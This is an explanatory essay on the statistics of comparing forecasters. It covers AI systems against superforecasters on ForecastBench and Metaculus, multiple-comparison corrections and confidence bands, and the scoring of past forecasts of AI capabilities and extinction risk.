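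ForecastBench's market questions can't support a margin that small. With a standard error of .012, the smallest margin with 80% power is about .036. Even if the AI system had answered an unlimited number of questions, the superforecasters' 57 questions would leave a standard error of .0086 and reduce that margin only to .025.

A margin of .025 would be too generous, because someone who copied the market price shown would come close to counting as equal to the superforecasters. Forecasters on ForecastBench see a market price ten days older than the one used for scoring. Dominus found that on 3,175 questions the older price had a Brier score of .0843 and the newer one .0767. A copier would therefore expect an adjusted score of about +.008, which is .025 behind the superforecasters.

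### The dispute over the human baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to clients, has a commercial interest in people staying ahead of AI. In *Not So Fast*, its reply to the parity claim, the company objects that the human forecasts are a snapshot from July 2024 of individual superforecasters working largely alone with little updating. It says discussion and revision are essential to how superforecasters work, and cites research in which teams consistently beat individuals.

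The age of the snapshot matters because it makes the comparison depend on the difficulty adjustment. It does not by itself put the superforecasters at a disadvantage, since they forecast events that were in the future at the time. Good Judgment's earlier article *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* called the adjustment a serious attempt to solve the problem but stressed that the comparison was still extrapolated. The objection about teamwork is stronger. The median of 39 superforecasters captures some of the benefit of pooling opinions, but none of the benefit of discussion or later news. The result can support parity with that median, which is a narrower claim than parity with the best forecasts people can produce.

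The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and no results appear to be out as of early October. If people and AI systems answer the same questions, analysts can use paired tests again, but there may still be too few market questions. The superforecasters' score differences from the market had a standard deviation of about .065. If their differences from an AI system vary as much, an equivalence test with a margin of .01 needs about 360 resolved market questions. The 2024 round had 90 market questions, of which 57 had resolved two years later.

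### Metaculus's contests on shared questions

Metaculus's contests between bots and professionals need no difficulty adjustment, because both sides answer the same questions. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals', so a negative score favours the professionals. The first four results in the table are from Metaculus (2026), and the last is from its newer report on spring 2026. That report gives a one-sided p-value of .247, which is doubled here to match the two-sided p-values implied by the earlier intervals.

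| Contest | Bot team's mean score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | .036 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | .079 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | .001 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | .00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | .49 |

Metaculus warns that the spring result "should not be confused with a tie", but the 90% interval is much better evidence of near-parity than the p-value alone. The interval runs from about −4.3 to +1.8, so an equivalence test would succeed with a margin of 5 points but fail with a margin of 4. A deficit of 5 points means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 5% less probability on average, for instance 57% instead of 60%. Metaculus did not set a margin in advance, so this calculation only illustrates the method.

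The interval is narrow because the two teams' forecasts have become more alike. The standard deviation of the score differences fell from about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 to about 18 in spring 2026, while the number of questions stayed nearly the same. The bots improved by 18.8 points between those contests, which is about four standard errors, so their improvement is much more certain than the remaining gap, provided the questions in the two contests were comparable.

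The result here depends on the choice of test. The professionals scored better on 64% of the 99 questions, and a sign test on about 63 wins would give a p-value near .01 in their favour. But the sign test ignores the size of each win, and the mean difference is small because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

Metaculus also tests a single team of bots against the professionals, rather than every bot. In spring 2026 it ranked 173 bots on questions that the professionals did not answer, combined the forecasts of the top ten, and tested that team on the 99 questions that both groups answered. If Metaculus had instead picked the leading bot on those 99 questions, that bot's score would have overstated its skill. Among 173 equally good bots with independent errors, the leader would on average appear 2.7 standard errors better than it was. The drawback of separate selection is that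 two thirds of the questions are used only to choose the team.

### The market price as a reference

An AI system can match superforecasters even if neither adds information beyond the market price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of .994 with the market prices in its prompt, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. A high rank on market questions may therefore reflect copying the price.

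Subtracting the market's score from each forecaster's doesn't remove this advantage. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, points out that when forecasters answer the same questions, the subtraction changes every average by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. The adjusted score does show whether a forecaster beat the market.

Vaticinus measures how much a forecaster's predictions add to the market price. It predicts outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and the forecast together, and records the improvement in log-likelihood. Across 25 rounds, the average gain from leading language models was about .001 nats per question (a nat is 1.44 bits), after a correction for the tendency of extra predictors to improve any fit. The gain from superforecasters was about .09 nats, but that figure comes from a single round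 with 23 superforecasters and 56 different questions. The measure is too noisy to rank individual systems, and the preprint comes from a group that develops forecasting systems.

Dominus compared the institute's baseline models with and without the market price in the prompt, on identical questions. The median market index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average these models' forecasts were worse than the price they were given.

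### Testing 527 forecasters at once

If an analyst runs 20 independent tests of true null hypotheses at the .05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − .95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 needs a p-value of .0025 or less. This keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated, but it makes real differences harder to detect.

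The Benjamini–Hochberg correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are false alarms. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most .05k/m, and rejects the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

The p-values from Metaculus's first four contests, .00001, .001, .036 and .079, show how the Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections differ. Bonferroni's threshold is .0125, which only the first two meet. The Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds are .0125, .025, .0375 and .05, so .036 also counts as significant, but .079 does not. Adding the spring 2026 contest lowers the third threshold to .03, and .036 no longer passes. The analyst should therefore decide which tests belong together before seeing the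 results.

Corrections can also remove apparent findings. Metaculus surveyed bot makers after the spring contest and tested 33 features of their bots for a link with performance. Four had p-values below .05, but none remained significant after correction. If the tests were independent and no feature mattered, four or more such results would occur about 8% of the time.

In August 2026, Dominus applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to 527 ForecastBench entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions, comparing each with the market price. At a false discovery rate of 5%, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. With 442 rejections, the p-value threshold is .042, so the correction is hardly stricter than an ordinary test. It is much stricter when testing for entries better than the market, because an entry that is the only one to pass needs a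 p-value below about .0001.

Dominus could not apply the Bonferroni correction, which has the same threshold of .05/527, or .000095, because the smallest possible p-value with 2,000 bootstrap samples is about .0005. Reaching that threshold would require at least 10,500 samples.

The count of 442 probably overstates how many entries were worse than the price they saw. These tests compare entries with the price on the due date, which contains ten more days of information than the price in the prompt. Given enough questions, a forecaster who copied the older price would count as significantly worse. When Dominus instead compared published index values with the score of such a copier, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries did no better. The tests also resample questions as if they were independent, which makes the intervals too narrow if one event moved several markets.

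Before correction for multiple comparisons, only Cassi's system (p = .004) and the superforecaster median (p = .017) were significantly better than the market. Luck could explain both results, since 90 of the 527 entries were not clearly worse than the market. If all 90 were exactly as good as the market, about two would appear significantly better by chance.

Dominus argues that these two p-values need no correction, because other people had named both forecasters in July, before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because of its leaderboard position, since much of the August data had already contributed to that position. A fair test would use only questions that resolved after the July announcement, much as Metaculus tests its bot team on questions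 that weren't used to choose the team.

### Simultaneous confidence bands

In a chart with a hundred ordinary 95% intervals, several will usually miss their true values. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) constructs intervals wide enough to contain all the true values at once with a chosen probability. The intervals can be for average scores or skill scores, across many forecasters, subjects or time horizons.

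The analyst bootstraps all the forecasters' scores together, in blocks if the scores are correlated over time, to get a standard error for each skill score. Each interval then extends c standard errors on either side of the observed skill score, with the same c for every forecaster.

There are two ways to choose c. The Bonferroni band uses the normal critical value for a threshold of .05 divided by the number of intervals. For the sup-t band, c is the 95th percentile of the largest deviation in each resample, measured in standard errors. The sup-t band is narrower than the Bonferroni band when the scores are correlated, as they are when every forecaster is compared with the same reference. For ten intervals, c is 2.81 with Bonferroni and about 2.72 with sup-t if each pair of scores has a correlation of .5, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval.

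The bands widen slowly as forecasters are added. Bonferroni's c is 3.48 for 100 intervals and 3.90 for 527, so bands for all 527 entries in Dominus's analysis would be about twice as wide as the ordinary intervals.

A Bonferroni correction must count every forecaster who could have been selected. The top ten bots in Metaculus's spring contest had average scores from 13.2 to 18.9, with ordinary 95% intervals about 8.5 points wide. Correcting for ten bots would widen the intervals to about 12 points, but these were the top ten of 173, and correcting for all 173 would widen them to almost 16 points.

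Pohle and colleagues tested 90% bands on simulated scores. When the scores were independent over time, both kinds of band contained all the true values close to 90% of the time, while ordinary intervals did so far less often. Strong correlation over time made the bands too narrow, especially with only 100 periods. They recommend Bonferroni bands for time series because the extra width partly offsets this error. With 400 periods and almost 400 skill scores, Bonferroni bands still contained all the true values about 80% of the time under the strongest correlation tested.

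They also show that two results can both be "not significant" but leave very different losses plausible. Their example uses 116 quarters of US economic forecasts from two versions of a model, one of which let its parameters change over time. The version with changing parameters had a skill of 1.8% for forecasts of average values (90% interval −14.4% to 18%) and 6.2% for forecasts of the full probability distribution (−2.3% to 14.7%). Neither result is significant, but the second makes a loss of more than 2.3% unlikely, while the first is compatible with a loss as large as 14.4%.

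## Forecasts of AI capabilities

Records of AI capability forecasts rarely contain more than a few dozen resolved questions, and their outcomes tend to share causes. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on what an analyst counts as one observation.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Participants debated for four months, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved, and the Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate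 overall.

However, both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to four actual results. Three are scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

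| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If the four results are independent, multiplying the ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four may have a single cause: AI progressed faster than people expected. In that case they amount to one observation, and the geometric mean of the ratios, 2.8 to 1, is a better measure of the evidence. An average correlation of .5 would leave 1.6 effective observations and odds of roughly 5 to 1. By the covariance formula, correlated outcomes weaken the evidence most when one group gives the higher probability every time, as the experts did.

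P-values vary just as much. The experts scored better on all four questions, so the sign test gives 2/16, or .125, the lowest value possible with four questions. If we score each result as an event that happened, the mean Brier scores are .58 for the experts and .82 for the superforecasters, and the paired t-test gives p = .015. The t-test estimates precision from how similar the four differences are, and they range from −.12 to −.32, but a shared cause would also make them similar.

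Even the independent calculation probably overstates the evidence. If each percentage is the chance of a result at least as good as the actual one, comparing the percentages favours whichever group expected more progress. Someone certain that every benchmark would reach 100% would have beaten both groups. A fair comparison uses the probability density that each group gave to the actual score. If both groups' forecasts followed normal distributions with the same spread, the odds would fall from 65:1 to about 16:1. An analyst with the full distributions could avoid the problem by using the CRPS.

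These four questions also stand out because their results were surprising. Experts also expected faster change than superforecasters did in climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, against the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, they forecast .60 million tonnes, against .32 and an actual .01. Adding these two questions reduces the experts' lead to four to two, with a sign test p-value of .69. The overall parity between the groups may come partly from optimism that made experts more accurate on AI but less accurate elsewhere.

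The institute's own comparison found a gap in accuracy of .18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups, which it reported as not statistically significant. If the 169 participants had formed two equal groups, the gap would have needed to be about .30 to be significant, accounting for the sampling of participants but not of questions. The result is compatible with equal accuracy, but the comparison was not an equivalence test.

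### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing good Python code. For each task, the researchers gave the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) judged that AI had achieved ten of the tasks and calculated a Brier score of .19 for the median forecasts. A revised version reports a score of .21.

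Levermore also scored imaginary experts who expected every milestone 1.5 times later, or 1.5 times sooner, than the real experts did. In the revised version, they score .27 (.26 in its summary) and .29, respectively. He concluded that the real experts were "pretty accurate".

His table of milestones allows a paired test. Each forecast gives three probabilities, each with a date, and we can score it by the highest probability whose date had passed, or as zero if none had. This reproduces his .21 and .27 but gives .25, not .29, for the sooner forecasts. The real experts' lead over the later forecasts is .057 with a standard error of .036, so the paired t-test gives p = .13. Moving the forecasts sooner changes the score on only six tasks, and the exact sign-flip test gives p = .19. Neither gap clearly exceeds noise, even if we assume the tasks are independent. That assumption is doubtful because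 some are closely related: two concern Atari games and two concern writing pop songs.

Errors in judging whether milestones were met add more uncertainty. The score rose from .19 to .21 between the two versions, and neither explains why. The changes are consistent with a swap of two judgments, which would keep the number of milestones counted as met at ten, as in both versions. Changing a milestone with a 10% forecast to met would add .025 to the score, and changing one with a 50% forecast to not met would leave the score unchanged. The same swap would raise the score for the sooner forecasts by about .03 and leave the score for the later forecasts about the same, which matches the reported changes.

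Levermore's 90% interval for the number of milestones met is 7 to 15. The experts would score .34 if five more of the 10% milestones counted as met, and .14 if three fewer did. Their lead over the later forecasts is less sensitive to most of the judgments, but it would shrink from .057 to .007 if a second judge decided that two of the three 50% milestones counted as met had not been met.

A constant forecast of 31%, the share of milestones that AI met, would have scored .215, almost the same as the experts. Nobody knew that share in 2016, but the comparison shows that the experts' score is little evidence that they could tell which tasks would come first. Levermore tested this by randomly reassigning the forecasts among the milestones once, which gave a score of .31. One draw is too few for a useful p-value, because the lowest value the Monte Carlo formula can then give is .5. Over all possible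 reassignments, the average score is .27, and 5.4% score at least as well as the experts did. This gives a borderline one-sided p-value of .054, which is the best evidence of skill in this record.

The wording of a question can affect a forecast's score as much as the forecaster's skill does. When the survey asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song, the median answer was in ten years. When it asked for the chance of this happening within ten years, the median was 27.5%. If no such song appears within ten years, the Brier scores for these answers are .25 and .08. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects, along with anchoring and selection bias, among the limits of expert surveys.

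A survey designer can make outcomes easier to judge by asking whether AI has publicly done a task, not whether it would be "feasible" for a leading laboratory. Two judges who have not seen the forecasts can then rule separately, and the analyst can report the score under each judge's rulings. It also helps to state in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, as *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) does when grading a well-known essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027.

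The survey's median forecast gave 15 of the 32 milestones an even chance of being met by 2026, its ten-year mark. A new Brier score would be uninformative about those 15, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone is met. The number of them that were met would still be a rough test of calibration.

### The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

In the Metaculus AI Progress tournament, the crowd's forecasts were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and research papers, and these errors cancelled in the pooled test. For that test, Prieto recorded the percentile of the crowd's forecast at which each actual value fell. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the share of questions below any percentile and the share expected if the forecasts were calibrated. With the 69 resolved questions, the gap must exceed about 16 percentage points to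 be significant. The pooled gap was not significant, but in a regression, benchmarks differed from each of the other three categories (p < .01).

Those p-values assume the questions are independent. Prieto attributed the largest misses on computing power to a jump in the price of graphics chips, probably caused by supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. One price spike can cause errors in every forecast of computing power per dollar, so those questions may provide little more information than a single observation.

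Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus asked whether the category biases might be a statistical artefact. Prieto was about 80% confident that the crowd had underestimated benchmarks, but thought the evidence on the other categories was much weaker. Metaculus then opened a question about whether the bias would continue on future benchmark questions. Those questions would provide new data, which are the right test for a pattern found by dividing old data into groups.

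Mühlbacher also objected to the finding that about 70% of the forecasts beat a uniform distribution, which Prieto had described as narrowly beating chance. A perfect forecast for the sum of two dice gives more than the uniform probability only to the totals from 5 to 9, so it would "beat" the uniform distribution just two times in three.

### AI 2027 and the forecasts for 2025 and 2026

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes rapid progress towards AI systems that automate AI research. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the scenario's creators at the AI Futures Project, estimated that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Over the nine months to the end of 2025, that pace implies a lag of about three months behind the scenario. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an independent assessment, put the lag at about one month in autumn 2025,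 which implies a pace of over 80%.

The two gradings cover different dates and predictions, so luck, judgment and real changes in pace could all contribute to the gap. No test can separate these causes, because a scenario gives one path without probabilities. A proper score requires forecast probabilities of falling behind that path by one month, three months or a year. An analyst could bootstrap the individual measures to get an interval around 65%, but it would be too narrow, because a slow year delays most of the measures together.

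Grading by pace is also sensitive to the estimated starting level. One of the graders explained in a discussion at Second Thoughts that the low grade of 17% for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up research, came mostly from a revised estimate of the starting level. Suppose forecasters thought the speed-up was 20% and would reach 40%, but later decided that it had been 10% at the start and had since risen to 25%. Progress would be a quarter of what they predicted if measured from the original estimate, but three quarters if measured from the revised one. The group has since used estimates of uplift and revenue as inputs to its own forecasting model, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes, so an error in judging either one can carry over into later forecasts.

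Forecasts from a survey of 421 participants are easier to test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the participants' median forecasts for five benchmarks at the end of 2025 with the actual results.

| Benchmark | Before | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
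| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Progress exceeded the median forecast on four of the five benchmarks, though by very little on two. The sign test gives p = .375.

Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored slightly worse on these benchmarks than those who expected it later (Epoch AI reports p = .39 from a t-test). The test accounts for chance in who took part, but not in how fast AI progressed in 2025. The many participants were all scored on the same five outcomes, and those with short timelines gave higher forecasts, so faster progress would have improved many of their scores together.

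Some participants also gave 80% intervals. Across seven questions, five of them on these benchmarks, about 77.5% of the 906 intervals contained the actual value. If the intervals were independent, the shortfall from 80% would have a p-value of .06. But the share ranged from 58% for AI companies' revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified, because one unexpected result affects everyone's interval on that question. A t-test on the seven shares gives p = .45.

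We can already compare two of the 2026 forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel with results. In one, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems to be 14%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

The 33% score was only 5 correct answers out of 15, so the forecast error may be smaller than it looks. The exact 95% interval for the model's success rate on similar problems runs from 12% to 62%. A model with a true rate of 14% would solve five or more of the 15 problems about 5% of the time, and if ten such models had independent results, there would be a nearly 40% chance that at least one did so. The forecast was too low for the question as written, which asked for the best score, but the result is weaker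 evidence that experts misjudged what models could do.

The other forecast is for the longest software task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% success. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, the evaluation organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so its last respondents could have seen this result. A firm cut-off before any scheduled data release would rule out this possibility.

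Neither forecast can have a final score before the year ends. Both predict a record, which can only rise, so early results can only show that a forecast was too low. Questions about whether something will happen by a deadline have the same bias.

### How the choice of questions affects a test

Question writers prefer questions whose answers seem uncertain, which makes a tournament more interesting but reduces the statistical power of comparisons between forecasters. Suppose forecaster A's probabilities are exactly right and forecaster B's differ from them by ten percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting A's advantage, a test needs about 780 independent questions if the true probabilities are 50%, but about 280 if they are 10%, because the outcomes then vary less.

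The choice of questions also affects which reference forecast is hard to beat. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not outperform two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, and about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have scored poorly on a set limited to benchmarks about to improve rapidly.

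Average scores from different question sets can mislead because some sets are harder to forecast than others. Metaculus's mean log score, on a scale where higher is better, was .70 in the AI Progress tournament, 1.77 for the numeric questions in an earlier AI tournament and 2.17 for all its numeric questions. Mühlbacher pointed out that many questions in the AI Progress tournament closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for the site. This made the task harder, so the raw averages don't show whether the forecasters were less skillful in that tournament.

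A designer can write a list of eligible topics, such as every benchmark that several laboratories report, and draw questions from it at random. The list then defines the population of questions to which an interval for the score difference applies. The designer should also record the no-change and trend forecasts before the questions open, so that the published results can cover every question and not only those with surprising outcomes.

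### Benchmarks that saturate or change

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that tests meant to challenge models for years now saturate within months. Once the best score on a test is close to the maximum, competent forecasters give nearly the same answers, and the difference between their forecast scores is close to zero. Questions about such tests increase the sample size but add little evidence about which forecaster is better. However, some participants in the 2025 survey predicted RE-Bench scores above its theoretical maximum, which was about 1.8.

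A benchmark can also change while the question is open. The creators of OSWorld replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of the tasks rely on live websites. Epoch AI first published 66.3% as the final result and later corrected it to 72.6%. The correction raised the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

Benchmark scores also depend on who runs the test. For FrontierMath, the survey's updated starting figure of about 24% for the model o3 came from OpenAI, while the final result came from Epoch AI, whose own best measurement of o3 was 18.7%. A forecaster who extrapolated correctly from OpenAI's figure could have missed Epoch AI's final result.

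To avoid these problems, a designer can fix the version of the benchmark, the evaluator and the rules for running models, and keep a copy of the tasks. A rule written beforehand should void the question if nobody can run the original version at the deadline, since a judge who decides what to do after seeing the scores can favour one side. A question about when models will pass a given score stays informative for longer than one about next year's score. Small benchmarks also need repeated runs or more problems, as the 15 programming problems show.

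### A changing rate of progress

Forecasters' past errors don't reliably predict their future ones. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which forecasters predicted that the best MATH score would be 12.7% by June 2022. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many of them thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but progress was much faster than they expected. In a follow-up for 2023, the results were well within the range of Steinhardt's own forecasts, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The contest's forecasters again predicted scores that were too low, and experts predicted even lower ones.

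In the 2022 tournament, the experts were the more optimistic group on the same two benchmarks. Significance tests on the two contests would have favoured different groups, superforecasters in one and experts in the other, although both contests concern AI progress in much the same period. The groups' members and instructions differed between contests, so an analyst cannot pool the experts' records as if they came from the same forecaster.

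Forecasters can guess too low on some AI questions and too high on others, so the pace of AI is not a single factor that moves every question together. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The same forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. One participant wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that their forecasts had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

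An analyst who simulates a shared factor should therefore consider using one for benchmarks and another for commercial results, since a year of fast progress may not raise both. The designer can help by balancing questions across causes and asking for some forecasts conditional on a major advance, but regular rounds with new questions help more. If the same two groups take part each time, the analyst can average their score differences within each round and treat the round as one observation. The sign-flip test again needs at least six observations to reach significance, which would take at least six years at one round a year.

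### Short-term skill and long-term forecasts

People often want short-term records so they can decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, correlations between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risks, including extinction, were all close to zero and not significant. Even with all 169 participants, the test would usually miss a true correlation below about .15. Luck in the accuracy scores also weakens the observed correlation. If skill explains a quarter of the variation in those scores, a true correlation of .3 between skill and views on risk would appear as .15.

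A strong correlation would have shown which long-term views accurate short-term forecasters hold, but checking whether those views are right requires long-term outcomes. The evidence from other fields is mixed. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) examined geopolitical forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes in national borders, and accuracy fell faster on topics where expertise gave no advantage.

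For AI, Prieto found no relation between the log score and the time from a question's close to its resolution. The 95% interval for the slope runs from −.002 to +.002. If he measured time in days, the lower end of that interval corresponds to a fall of .73 over a year, more than the tournament's average score of .70. The data do not rule out a rapid loss of accuracy, and the longest questions had not yet resolved.

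Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the underlying difficulty as slow feedback combined with "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". A designer can ask the same people to forecast the same quantity for several dates, such as a measure of AI's economic effect after two, five and ten years. As the questions resolve, researchers can test whether accuracy at one horizon predicts accuracy at the next. The 2022 tournament allows a first comparison of this kind in 2030, when its next group of questions resolves.

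Long-term questions also need outcomes that a judge can recognise. Members of the LEAP expert panel forecast the chance that most of them will agree that human-level AI exists. This question can be resolved without a perfect definition, but it requires people to predict a future opinion as well as a technology. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report on the panel's first results after readers pointed out an error caused by this kind of framing, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. An analyst could score the two predictions separately if forecasters were asked separately about the event and the panel's later verdict.

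## Forecasts of AI risks

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median domain expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, a figure that readers discuss in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The experts' figure is nearly eight times as high, but neither forecast is due to be scored until 2100.

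The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000, which would leave practically nobody to score the forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that nobody could collect a prize for predicting it either. The forecasts will therefore be scored only if extinction doesn't happen, and those scores will favour the superforecasters, who gave it lower probabilities, even if the experts were right about the risk.

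A proper score also stops being proper under these conditions, because nobody will be there to record the penalty if the event happens. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p therefore expects a recorded Brier penalty of (1 − q)p², which is smallest at p = 0 whatever the value of q. The organisers instead offered bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts.

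Confidence intervals around the medians show how precisely the tournament measured opinion, so they do not help to decide which group is right. One reader of the announcement noted that, for extinction from all causes, the upper limits for several groups were only two to five times the lower limits. The intervals would be just as narrow if everyone shared the same mistake. The wording of a question can also change estimates by more than the gap between the groups. In a survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants.

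### The weight of a non-event

Suppose there were many independent risks like this one, each with forecasts of .38% and 3%, and observers who survived whatever happened. Each non-event would multiply the odds in favour of the lower forecast by .9962/.97, or 1.027. An analyst who began with even odds would be 50.7% confident in the lower forecast after one non-event. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 113 non-events in a row. Even if .38% were right, there would be a 35% chance of at least one event among the 113 risks.

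The lower forecast gains .0009 in Brier score from each non-event and loses .0515 from an event, so one event outweighs about 58 non-events, or about 78 under the log score.

Forecasts of less extreme outcomes are easier to test, but there is still too little data. For catastrophes from any cause by 2100, including those with many survivors, the medians were 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the lower forecast would take 24 independent non-events, and there is only one century to observe. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock as saying that nobody has worked out how to run a tournament that tests probabilities below 1%, and that nobody would live long enough to finish it.

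### Samples without the event

If 100 such risks pass without an event, the score difference is −.0009 on every one. The standard deviation is zero and the t statistic is infinite. Every bootstrap sample has the same mean, so the confidence interval has no width. Resampling cannot account for the .0515 loss that an event would bring, because the data contain no events.

These tests can therefore fail badly when the null hypothesis is true. The two forecasts have equal expected Brier scores if the true probability is 1.69%, halfway between them. A set of 100 risks then has an 18% chance of containing no events, in which case both the t-test and the bootstrap will show the lower forecast to be better with apparent certainty.

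Even with one event in a sample of 100, the width of the bootstrap interval would depend almost entirely on that observation. The lower forecast would still be slightly ahead in the full sample, but 37% of bootstrap samples would omit the event and 26% would include it at least twice, which would put the higher forecast ahead.

A valid test has to use the outcomes that could have occurred, as the Monte Carlo tests do. Under equal accuracy, the probability of n non-events in a row is .9831ⁿ, which is a one-sided p-value. The methods from earlier sections require very different numbers of non-events to favour .38% over 3%:

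| Method | Non-events in a row |
|---|---|
| t-test (invalid here) | 2 |
| Odds of 20 to 1 between the two forecasts | 113 |
| Exact one-sided test of equal accuracy, p < .05 | 176 |
| Bet that fully trusts the lower forecast, capital of 20 | 227 |
| 95% interval with the largest possible variance | about 3,400 |

The last number is so large because the cautious variance allows for true probabilities near one half, which nobody believes here.

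All of these numbers rest on the assumption that the risks are independent. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks, so the gap between two forecasters usually has the same sign on every risk. Correlated outcomes weaken a comparison most when the gaps have the same sign.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Smaller AI incidents are common enough that forecasts of them can be scored, but a forecast may lead people to prevent the incident. Suppose a forecaster correctly warns that each of many AI systems has a 20% chance of causing a serious incident, and the developers respond by adding safeguards that cut the chance to 10%. The forecaster's expected Brier score is then .10, which is worse than the .09 of a rival who said 10% all along. Without the safeguards, the forecaster's expected score would have been .16 and the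 rival's .17.

A low forecast can have the opposite effect. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* warns that users may treat a low risk as no risk and behave more dangerously. In both cases, the outcome used to score the forecast comes after people have reacted to it, and adding more questions of the same kind only makes the wrong ranking more statistically significant.

An organiser can keep forecasts secret until the questions resolve, but that withholds warnings from the people who could use them. The organiser can also ask for two probabilities, one if developers adopt safeguards and one if they don't, and score only the one whose condition is met.

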